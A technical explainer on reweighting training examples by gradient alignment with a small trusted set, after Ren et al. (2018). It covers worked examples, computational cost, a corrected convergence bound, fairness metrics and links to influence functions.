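# Reweighting Training Examples by Gradient Similarity: The Method of Ren et al. (2018) and Its Use for Fairness

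## Weighted training, trusted data and measures of group fairness

Example reweighting trains a machine-learning model with some examples counting for more than others. Statisticians have used weights since the 1950s to make a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another, and AdaBoost (1997) concentrates each new classifier on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. These methods fix the rule for the weights in advance. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, instead compute the weights afresh at every training step by comparing each training example with a small set of examples whose labels they trust. They designed the method for data with wrong labels or rare classes. Other researchers have since applied the same approach to fairness, where the aim is a model that serves, say, women and men equally well.

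### From the loss to the weighted loss

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Given an image, it returns a probability for each possible label. The loss on an example measures how bad that output is. Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1. The loss is calculated from the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong.

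The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter, and it gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving every parameter a little way against its derivative lowers the loss. To do this with the whole training set at every move would be slow, so practitioners draw a small random sample, a mini-batch (100 images in most of Ren and colleagues' experiments), and move against the average gradient of that sample. This is one step of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

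$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $f_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, $n$ is the size of the mini-batch, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which controls how far the parameters move. A training run repeats this update tens of thousands of times.

Ordinary training gives each of the $N$ training examples the same say. Weighted training minimises

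$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where the example weight $w_i$ is the number that multiplies the loss of example $i$. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a weight also scales the pull of its example on the parameters. Take a model with one parameter and a mini-batch of three examples with gradients 1, 1 and −4. With equal weights of one third the combined gradient is −2/3, and SGD raises the parameter. With weights of one half, one half and zero it is 1, and SGD lowers it. A single weight has reversed the direction of learning. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because minimising a negative loss tends to make training unstable, which is easy to see with cross-entropy: it has no upper limit, so the optimiser could go on for ever making the model worse on an example with a negative weight.

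### Why the training data cannot choose the weights

It is hard to tell whether that third example should have lost its influence. Most schemes base the weight on the loss, but some give high-loss examples more weight and others give them less.

Methods for handling wrong labels favour examples with a low loss. A network tends to learn the broad patterns in its data before it memorises the exceptions, so early in training a mislabelled example usually has a high loss. Co-teaching, a well-known method of this type, trains two networks side by side, each on the examples that have a low loss in the other. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested it on tissue images from nine classes of similar size after giving about half of the training images a wrong label. Final accuracy was 56.5% with ordinary training and 86.5% with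 Co-teaching.

People who work on rare classes or neglected groups favour examples with a high loss, on the reasoning that a model does worst on what it has seldom seen. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), for example, trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains again with more weight on the training examples that the first model got wrong. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) explains that this helps because the first model relies on easy cues that hold for most of the data, so its errors come mainly from the minority groups for which those cues fail. The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, with most water birds shown over water. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects figures in which ordinary training reaches 97.3%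 accuracy on average but only 62.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. JTT raises the worst-combination accuracy to 83.8%.

Each rule works as long as the data have only the fault it assumes. Ma and colleagues also ran Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images in which one of the seven classes is far larger than the rest, with 20% of the labels wrong. For two of the small classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. Co-teaching discarded every correct example of both classes early in training and finished with zero accuracy on them. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training.

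Giving more weight to high-loss examples also fails when many labels are wrong. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, two methods put more weight on the mislabelled examples and lost accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains a network's last layer, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Group DRO, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes as minimising the largest of the groups' average losses, fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, even though it had the group labels of every training example.

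*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a closer analysis of the losses would separate the two kinds of high-loss example. In its benchmark, a small classifier learned from the features of a fixed, pre-trained image model, and 40% of the labels had the kind of error a clinician might make, with one kind of lesion mistaken for a similar one. The loss distributions of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped by 61%.

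Losses alone also cannot, in principle, distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs of white vehicles, 980 are labelled "van" and 20 are labelled "ambulance". The 20 may really be ambulances, which a self-driving car needs to recognise, or an annotator may have mislabelled them. A model that has so far learned to answer "van" has a high loss on all 20 either way, so any rule that uses only the losses gives them the same weights, although the right weights are large if the labels are correct and zero if they are wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" unless someone defines an unbiased test set, and that a small trusted set is needed to guide training.

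Trusted examples may not be strictly necessary, because the outside information can also be an assumption. Ma and colleagues point out that low-loss methods usually assume that the user knows what share of the labels is wrong. But some information has to come from outside the training data, and a few carefully checked examples are often easier to get than a reliable estimate of the error rate. Jo and colleagues' method supports the use of such examples. It weights each training example by its closeness to a small validation set with clean labels and known groups, and it still reached 85.3% on the worst combination with 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped. AFR also had the group labels of the validation set, but took its weights from the losses.

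### Two nested optimisations

A trusted set (other authors say clean validation set, exemplar set or meta set) makes it possible to state exactly what good weights are. Let it have $M$ examples, with losses $f_j^{v}$. Ren and colleagues write the problem in two parts:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j^{v}\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

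The upper line describes training, which finds the parameters with the lowest weighted loss for given weights $w$. The lower line defines the best weights as those whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the trusted set. This average loss is the target objective, and it depends on the weights only through the trained model.

The trusted examples have reliable labels, but there are too few of them to train on alone. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues had 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network trained only on those images reached 46.6% accuracy, while one trained on the full training set, with 40% of its labels corrupted, reached 68.0%. In the nested problem, the model therefore learns from the large set, and the small set is used to determine how much weight each training example gets.

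Finding the best weights directly takes a lot of computation. Evaluating one choice of weights means training a model to the end and measuring it on the trusted set. Improving that choice requires knowing how the result would change with each weight, and the most direct way to learn this is to alter one weight slightly and train again. The CIFAR-10 experiment used roughly 45,000 training images and 60,000 steps per run, so a single adjustment of the weights would take about 45,000 runs, or 2.7 billion steps. There are more efficient ways to get the same derivatives, but the outer problem still requires a new trained model whenever the weights change. Ren and colleagues avoid this repeated training. At each SGD step, they score the examples in the mini-batch by how well their gradients agree with the gradient of the trusted loss, and set the weights from the scores.

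### What fairness measures count

The target objective in the nested problem need not be an average loss. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the nested structure but replaces the average with a combination of the losses of different groups. The choice of combination determines which notion of fairness the weights promote. There are several such notions, and the same model can satisfy one while violating another.

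The group fairness measures all use a sensitive attribute, a feature such as sex or race that divides people into groups. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. A "positive" is someone who does repay, and the lender approves those the model predicts to be positive. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 45 | 12 |
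| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 5 | 8 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 10 | 3 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 40 | 27 |
| All applicants | 100 | 50 |

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The model approves 55 of 100 applicants in group A (55%) and 15 of 50 in group B (30%), so it misses parity by 25 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this measure. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, provided the percentages match. Second, it can rule out a perfect model. In this example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so a lender who approved exactly those people would still show a gap of 10 points. For some tasks, equal rates are clearly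 the wrong requirement. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men for biological reasons.

Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead. It looks only at the people who deserve the good outcome and requires that the model identify the same share of them in every group. This share is the true positive rate. In the table it is 45 of 50 in group A, or 90%, and 12 of 20 in group B, or 60%. A perfect model always passes, because it identifies everyone. (Their stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, which here are 10 of 50, or 20%, and 3 of 30, or 10%.)

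True positive rate disparity (TPRD) measures departures from equal opportunity as the largest gap between groups in the true positive rate, here 30 percentage points. The maximum false negative rate is the largest share of actual positives that the model misses in any group, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), in *FORML*, report both alongside accuracy, which does not show how errors differ between groups. On a task using photographs of celebrities, with gender as the sensitive attribute, a network given ordinary training had 81.7% accuracy but a TPRD of 24.9 percentage points and a maximum false negative rate of 36.5%.

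Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. The model is right about 85 of 100 applicants in group A and 39 of 50 in group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 78%, compared with 83% overall. The figure depends a good deal on how one defines the groups. Research on Waterbirds and similar datasets usually defines a group by the attribute and the true label together. Splitting the lender's applicants this way gives four groups. The model is least accurate for the people in group B who would repay, and worst-group accuracy drops to 60%. Under this definition, the measure is closely related to the maximum false negative rate, but it also covers the people who would default.

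A gap between groups can close because the model gets worse for one group. Suppose the lender's model refused 15 more of the good applicants in group A. Its true positive rate there would fall to 60% and TPRD would be zero, but nobody in group B would be better off. The maximum false negative rate would stay at 40% and the two-group worst-group accuracy would fall from 78% to 70%, so a reader who also saw those numbers would not mistake the smaller gap for an improvement.

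Ionescu and colleagues found a milder form of this in simulations of a common scheme that sets the weights from the counts of each group and label. When the group with the higher rate of true cases was also the smaller one, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. That increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

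## Scoring an example by the direction of its gradient

To avoid the repeated training, Ren and colleagues evaluate the weights using the model after one SGD step instead of the fully trained model. For each example in the current mini-batch, they compute how the trusted loss after that step would change with the example's weight, which reduces to a dot product of two gradients.

### From a trial step to a weight

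At step $t$ the model has parameters $\theta_t$. The algorithm draws a mini-batch of $n$ training examples and a second mini-batch of $m$ trusted examples, whose average loss is

$$G(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j^{v}(\theta).$$

Each training example gets a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$. The look-ahead step is an SGD update that uses these provisional weights:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

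The algorithm later discards $\hat\theta$. Its only purpose is to make the trusted loss a function of the provisional weights, so that it has a derivative with respect to each of them. This derivative is the hypergradient. A small increase in $\epsilon_i$ shifts the look-ahead point in the direction $-\alpha \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$, and the trusted loss responds to the shift according to its own gradient there. The chain rule multiplies the two:

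$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i} G\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) = -\alpha \, \nabla G\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

Ren and colleagues evaluate this at $\epsilon = 0$. With every weight at zero the sum in the look-ahead step vanishes, so $\hat\theta(0) = \theta_t$ and the model has not moved at all. Both gradients then belong to the current parameters:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \epsilon_i}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha \, s_i, \qquad s_i = \nabla G(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

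Here $\nabla G(\theta_t)$ is the target gradient and $s_i$ is the alignment score of example $i$. The equality is exact. A small SGD step on example $i$ alone would lower the trusted loss if $s_i$ is positive and raise it if $s_i$ is negative.

Three operations turn the scores into weights. Lowering the trusted loss means moving against the hypergradient, so the sign flips. Negative results become zero, since the method allows no negative weights. The rest are divided by their sum:

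$$\tilde w_i = \max(\eta \alpha s_i, 0), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

The step size for the weights, $\eta$, cancels in the division, as does $\alpha$, so the method adds no step size for the user to tune. Dividing by the sum also keeps the total weight of the batch at one, as in ordinary training with $n$ weights of $1/n$. Ren and colleagues warn that without this division, the scores could change the effective learning rate. If no example in the batch has a positive score, they set every weight to zero, so the batch contributes nothing to the update.

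The real update then starts again from $\theta_t$ and uses the weights $w_i$. Influence functions use similar reasoning, but they estimate how one example's weight affects the fully trained model instead of the next step.

### A batch of four examples

Suppose a model has two parameters, the target gradient is $(1, 1)$, and a mini-batch contains four training examples, P, Q, R and S. The score of P is the dot product of its gradient with the target gradient, $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$. The positive scores add up to 4, so P gets a weight of $3/4$. The last two columns repeat the calculation with cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths.

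| Example | Gradient | Alignment score | Weight | Cosine similarity | Weight from cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Q | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| R | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| S | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The weighted gradient is about $(1.69, 0.69)$, and its dot product with the target gradient is 2.375. With equal weights, the gradient is $(0.625, 0.25)$ and the dot product is 0.875. To a first approximation, the weighted step therefore lowers the trusted loss 2.7 times as much. Most of that gain comes from a longer step, because the two gradients point in almost the same direction, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the target.

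The dot product depends on both the direction and the size of a gradient. R and S have the same score, although S's gradient is much closer to the target direction, because R's gradient is more than twice as long. If S's gradient were ten times longer, at $(5, 0)$, its score would rise from 0.5 to 5 and its weight from 0.125 to 0.59, while its cosine similarity would stay at 0.71. The update multiplies the gradient by this weight, so the gradient's size counts twice, and S's contribution would grow 47-fold.

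One reason to count the gradient's size is that an example with a large gradient moves the trusted loss more per unit of weight. But mislabelled examples also tend to have large gradients, and one that scores above zero by chance can dominate the batch. Two recent experiments favour cosine similarity, both in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers rather than from labels. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards for half of a set of mathematics problems with coin flips. They then ranked the problems by how well their gradients agreed with the gradient on a small trusted set, and trained a language model on the top-ranked ones. Ranking by cosine similarity gave higher test accuracy than ranking by dot product and separated sound problems from corrupted ones more clearly. At the start of training, only 17.8% of the problems selected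 by cosine similarity were corrupted.

*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the dot product and cosine similarity as rewards for a "proposer" that generates problems for a "solver". On unfamiliar problems, the dot product led early, but cosine similarity overtook it around step 160. On familiar problems, cosine similarity averaged 58.3% accuracy over steps 150 to 200, against 56.0% for the dot product. Each score was tested in only one run. Yang and colleagues also have a special reason to ignore the gradient's length, because their training method rescales the rewards for each problem, which distorts the length but preserves the expected direction. Ordinary classification has no such rescaling, so these findings don't establish which score is better for the image classifiers that Ren and colleagues trained.

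### What the method approximates

The dot product is the exact derivative at zero, but using it to set the weights approximates the nested problem in three ways. The most drastic approximation is to evaluate the weights on the model after one more training step instead of on the fully trained model.

The method also takes only one gradient step on the weights, starting from zero, instead of finding the weights that minimise the trusted loss after each look-ahead. The derivative at zero measures the effect of giving one example a very small weight while the others stay at zero, so it misses the effect of combining examples. In the batch above, Q has a negative score and gets no weight, yet weights of 0.6 on P and 0.4 on Q give a combined gradient of $(0.8, 0.8)$, exactly in the target direction. Whether that combination is better depends on the step size and the curvature of the trusted loss.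 Suppose the trusted loss is half the squared distance from the model's parameters to a fixed point, so that it currently equals 1. With a step size of 0.1, the method's weights reduce it to 0.78, while the combination of P and Q reduces it only to 0.85. With a step size of 1, the method's weights overshoot and leave it at 0.29, while the combination reduces it to 0.04.

The error may be small when the steps are small. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) used the same dot products to estimate how much each text contributes to the training of GPT-2, a language model. Its first-order estimate of the change in loss on a held-out text was generally within 10% of the true change over one update. Adding a term for curvature reduced the error to below 4%. That term also lowers the value of an example when the batch contains near-copies of it, which the dot product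 alone does not do.

The remaining approximation is in the target gradient, which is computed from $m$ trusted examples that may be only a sample of the trusted set. An error in this gradient changes every score in the batch. If the target gradient in the example above had been $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, R's weight would have been 0.5 instead of 0.125, and P's would have been 0.33 instead of 0.75.

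The position of the division by the sum turns out to matter too. Ren and colleagues divide after they have taken the derivative. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, analyse methods that divide inside the look-ahead step, so that raising one example's weight automatically lowers the share of the others. The derivative then depends on

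$$s_i - \sum_k p_k s_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the current share of example $k$ in the total weight. An example gains weight only if its alignment exceeds the weighted average of the batch. With equal shares in the worked batch the average is 0.875, so P gains and R and S lose, although both would lower the trusted loss.

If the weights also carry over from step to step, the examples that gain weight raise the average that the others must exceed. Du and colleagues prove that, if the alignments stay constant and one example has the highest, its share of the weight tends to 1. The outcome was less extreme in their experiments with synthetic images, but a single example in a batch of 64 or 256 still held between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight. They describe their simplified model as basically the setting of Ren and colleagues, but the published algorithm differs in both respects because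 it leaves the look-ahead weights undivided and resets them to zero at every step. One example can still get most of a batch's weight, as P shows, but that weight does not build up over training.

### The score layer by layer

In a network made of fully connected layers, the alignment score has a form that shows which examples it favours. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. To compute gradients, the software works backwards from the loss and finds, for each layer, an error signal: the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the non-linear function. Write $z_{i,l-1}$ for the input that example $i$ delivers to layer $l$ and $g_{i,l}$ for its error signal there. The gradient for that layer's matrix is the outer product $z_{i,l-1}\, g_{i,l}^{\top}$, a table in which every input entry multiplies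 every error entry. The dot product of two such tables splits into two smaller dot products, and adding up the layers and averaging over the trusted batch gives

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(z^{v}_{j,l-1} \cdot z_{i,l-1}\big)\big(g^{v}_{j,l} \cdot g_{i,l}\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the superscript $v$ marks a trusted example.

Suppose a training example has input $(1, 2)$ and error signal $(3, -1)$, and a trusted example has input $(2, 1)$ and error signal $(1, 1)$. Their gradient tables have rows $(3, -1), (6, -2)$ and $(2, 2), (1, 1)$, and the dot product of the tables is $6 - 2 + 6 - 2 = 8$. The dot product of the inputs is $2 + 2 = 4$ and that of the error signals is $3 - 1 = 2$, and multiplying these gives the same result, $4 \times 2 = 8$.

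The product is large when the network represents two examples similarly and they need the same correction, and negative when the representations are similar but the corrections are opposite. A trusted example whose representation at a given layer is unrelated to the training example's adds little at that layer. Many networks use a non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero, so the inputs to their later layers are never negative, and only the error signals can make the product negative there.

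This form explains how the method can separate rare examples from mislabelled ones when the loss cannot. Suppose the model gives each of the 20 photographs of white vehicles labelled "ambulance" a probability of 0.9 for "van" and 0.1 for "ambulance". With cross-entropy loss, the error signal at the output is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere, which is $(0.9, -0.9)$ for the label "ambulance". Suppose also that the trusted set contains a photograph that gives the last layer the same input, scaled so that the input similarity is 1. If its trusted label is "ambulance", its error signal is also $(0.9, -0.9)$, and the last layer contributes $0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62$ to the score of each of the 20. If its trusted label is "van", its error signal is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the contribution is $-0.18$. The loss on the 20 photographs is 2.30 in both cases, so only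 the trusted label determines whether the last layer's contribution raises or lowers their weight. A trusted set with no similar photograph would not provide this way to tell the two cases apart.

### The published algorithm and its cost

The layer formula needs separate handling for each type of layer. Ren and colleagues instead publish an algorithm that works with any network by leaving the derivatives to automatic differentiation, the facility in machine-learning software that computes gradients. One training step runs as follows:

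1. Draw a training batch and a trusted batch.
2. Run the training batch through the network, set every $\epsilon_i$ to zero and form the weighted loss $\sum_i \epsilon_i f_i(\theta_t)$.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters and take the look-ahead step.
4. Run the trusted batch through the network at the look-ahead parameters and average its losses.
5. Differentiate that average with respect to each $\epsilon_i$.
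6. Flip the signs, set negative values to zero and divide by the sum.
7. Compute the gradient of the training loss with the new weights and update the original parameters $\theta_t$.

The gradient in item 3 is zero because every weight is zero, so the look-ahead parameters equal the current ones. The software must still carry out the step to record how the gradient depends on $\epsilon$. To compute the weights in item 5, it backpropagates through the trusted batch and then through the backward pass of item 3. Ren and colleagues call this a backward-on-backward pass.

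Ren et al. estimate that the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training, which follows if every pass takes about the same time. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per step. The reweighting algorithm makes a forward and a backward pass on each of the two batches, a backward-on-backward pass, and a final backward pass for the weighted update, six in total. A smaller trusted batch would reduce the time. Patil, Boardley and colleagues (2024) give the same figure and reasoning in *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* (2021) adds that the method also takes more GPU memory, because the software must hold the intermediate results of the passes for the second-order calculation.

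Measured slowdowns have been larger. Müller, Biedenkapp and Hutter (2021), in *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward*, timed a gradient through one SGD step on a WideResNet-28-10, the network that Ren and colleagues used for some of their CIFAR experiments. A training step took about 6.4 times as long as usual and needed roughly three times the memory, even though their version avoided a separate trusted pass by using the next training batch in place of a trusted batch. The slowdown will vary with hardware and software, but a factor of three looks optimistic for a network of that kind.

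The layer formula can score every example without storing a separate gradient for each, which would take a billion numbers for a batch of 100 and a network of 10 million parameters. It needs only the layer inputs and error signals, which are far smaller and which an ordinary backward pass already produces. Wang and colleagues run the training batch and the held-out example through the network together and compute all the dot products after a single backward pass. On a small GPT-2 model, this took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than computing the gradients one by one. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer method to avoid storing the separate gradients. For reweighting, the software could then multiply each example's error signals by its weight and obtain the weighted update without another backward pass.

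The shortcut requires that the examples in a batch do not affect one another inside the network. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, breaks this condition because it rescales each layer's values with statistics from the whole batch. Wang and colleagues also point out that their technique does not carry over directly to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter separately. With Adam, the plain dot product only approximates the effect of the real step.

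### The score as a slope

The alignment score can also be read from the side of the training example. Move the parameters a small distance $\tau$ along the target gradient and watch the loss of example $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{d}{d\tau} f_i\big(\theta_t + \tau \nabla G(\theta_t)\big)\Big|_{\tau=0}.$$

The score is the slope of the training example's loss along the trusted gradient. The trusted loss rises in that direction, so an example has a positive score if its loss rises too. In the batch of four, moving the parameters by 0.01 times the trusted gradient $(1, 1)$ raises P's loss by about 0.03, lowers Q's by 0.005, and raises R's and S's by 0.005 each. These changes are the alignment scores times 0.01. Because the dot product is symmetric, the score measures both how much a step on the training example helps the trusted set and how much a step on the trusted set helps the training example.

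Computing the scores from the slope avoids a backward-on-backward pass. The software computes the target gradient once, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and runs the training batch forward a second time to measure how each loss changes. Müller and colleagues compute the exact slope instead of a difference. For a fully connected layer, they multiply each example's input by the layer's target gradient, which gives the change in the layer's output if its parameters moved along that gradient. They then take the dot product of this change with the example's error signal. In the small case above, the input $(1, 2)$ times the trusted gradient gives $(4, 4)$, whose dot product with $(3, -1)$ is again 8. For such a layer, this takes only slightly more work than a forward pass.

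On the same WideResNet, their optimised version added less than 25% to the training time and less than 80% to the memory. It took its target gradient from the next training batch, which required no extra computation. A separate trusted batch would need its own forward and backward pass, but even if it were as large as the training batch, the total training time should stay well below the 6.4-fold time of the direct calculation.

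### Does the trusted loss always fall?

Ren and colleagues support the method with a lemma and a theorem about the trusted loss. Both use the whole trusted set as the trusted batch, so that $G$ is the same function at every step, and assume that the trusted examples also belong to the training set. They also assume that the trusted loss is smooth with constant $L$, so its gradient changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two parameter settings, and that every example's gradient has a length of at most $\sigma$.

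The lemma states that if the step size satisfies

$$\alpha \le \frac{2n}{L\sigma^2},$$

the trusted loss never rises from one step to the next, whatever training batches the algorithm draws. Averaged over the possible batches, it stays level only where the target gradient is zero. The theorem adds a rate. Over $T$ steps, the smallest expected squared length of the target gradient is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, so bringing it below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. That is also the rate at which SGD converges in ordinary training.

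The step-size limit does not survive a check of the proof in the appendix. Write $s_i^{+}$ for the score with negative values set to zero. The proof studies the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{+}\,\nabla f_i(\theta_t),$$

and smoothness gives the bound

$$G(\theta_{t+1}) \le G(\theta_t) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i^{+})^2 + \frac{L\alpha^2}{2n^2}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{+}\,\nabla f_i(\theta_t)\Big\|^2.$$

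The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction and the last term is the possible loss from overshooting. The appendix then replaces the squared length of the sum in the last term with the sum of the squared lengths, and cites the triangle inequality. A batch of $n$ identical gradients shows the error. If each term of the sum is the same vector $v$, the squared length of the sum is $n^2\|v\|^2$, while the sum of the squared lengths is only $n\|v\|^2$. The appendix has lost a factor of $n$. The correct inequality restores it, and the bound becomes

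$$G(\theta_{t+1}) \le G(\theta_t) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{L\sigma^2\alpha}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i^{+})^2.$$

The trusted loss is now certain not to rise if $\alpha \le 2/(L\sigma^2)$, a limit that no longer grows with the batch.

The mistake invalidates the lemma as well as its proof. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$ and a trusted loss that equals $\theta^2/2$ between −1 and 1 and continues as a straight line on either side, so that its slope never exceeds 1. The batch holds 100 identical training examples with a gradient of 1 everywhere. Then $L = \sigma = 1$, and the published limit allows any step size up to 200. If $\theta$ starts at 0.1 and the step size is 4, every score is 0.1, the update moves $\theta$ to $-0.3$, and the trusted loss rises from 0.005 to 0.045. A step size of exactly 2 moves $\theta$ to $-0.1$ and leaves the loss unchanged, so the true limit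 in this example is $2/(L\sigma^2)$.

The theorem holds with the smaller limit and a different constant, so the rate of convergence stands. *ReFine* (2024), a reweighting method for predicting extreme events in time series, repeats the published limit of $2n/(L\sigma^2)$ in its own convergence result. Practitioners seldom know $L$ or $\sigma$ for a neural network and do not set step sizes from such limits, so the error has probably not ruined any training runs. But the theorem guarantees convergence for a much narrower range of step sizes than the published limit implies, narrower by a factor of 100 for the batches of 100 that Ren and colleagues used.

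A wider gap separates the proof from practice. The update in the proof uses the raw positive scores, whereas the algorithm divides them by their sum. Raw scores shrink as the target gradient shrinks, so the steps in the proof become smaller near a point where the trusted loss is flat. Normalised weights add up to one however small the scores are. In the terms of the proof, the algorithm takes a step of size

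$$\frac{\alpha n}{\sum_i s_i^{+}},$$

which grows without limit as the scores approach zero. In the one-parameter example with $\theta = 0.1$, normalised weights and a step size of 0.25 move the parameter to $-0.15$ and raise the trusted loss from 0.005 to about 0.011, although 0.25 is far below even the corrected limit of 2. For any fixed step size there is a starting point close enough to the minimum for this to happen. Ren and colleagues reduce the learning rate during training, which makes such overshoots smaller, but their lemma does not cover the algorithm that they ran.

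The proof also relies on the assumption that the trusted examples belong to the training set. The target gradient is the average of the trusted examples' gradients, so unless it is zero, at least one trusted example has a positive score. Some possible training batch therefore contains an example that lowers the trusted loss. If the training set held no trusted examples, every score could be negative while the trusted loss was still high, and the weights would all be zero.

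Even if the trusted loss were guaranteed to fall, the network might still predict poorly on new data, because it can memorise a small trusted set. Ren and colleagues expect the much larger training set to prevent this, and Yang and colleagues found evidence for the same idea in reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained directly on their trusted problems, accuracy on those problems was higher than when they used them to select training data, but the gain did not carry over to the test sets.

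## What a single step leaves out

The most drastic approximation behind the alignment score is judging the weights by the model after a single step. The score leaves out the curvature of the training loss, the effect of later steps, the choice of optimiser, and the other examples in the batch. Any of these can change which of two examples deserves more weight.

### The curvature of the training loss

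Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions, which estimate an example's effect on the fully trained model, from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss on $N$ training examples. Give example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimum moves to

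$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_k(\theta) + \epsilon f_i(\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f_k(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla f_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla f_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla f_i(\hat\theta).$$

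Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The chain rule then gives the effect on the trusted loss:

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon} G(\hat\theta_\epsilon)\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla G(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla f_i(\hat\theta).$$

The one-step hypergradient is $-\alpha \, \nabla G \cdot \nabla f_i$. The influence function evaluates the gradients at different parameters and has the inverse Hessian in place of the constant $\alpha$. Using $\alpha$ amounts to assuming that the training loss curves equally in every direction.

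Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as a measure of the other training examples' resistance. Where the training loss curves steeply, a small change in the parameters raises the loss on the other examples a lot, so adding weight to one example cannot move the minimum far. The same extra weight moves the minimum much further where the loss is nearly flat.

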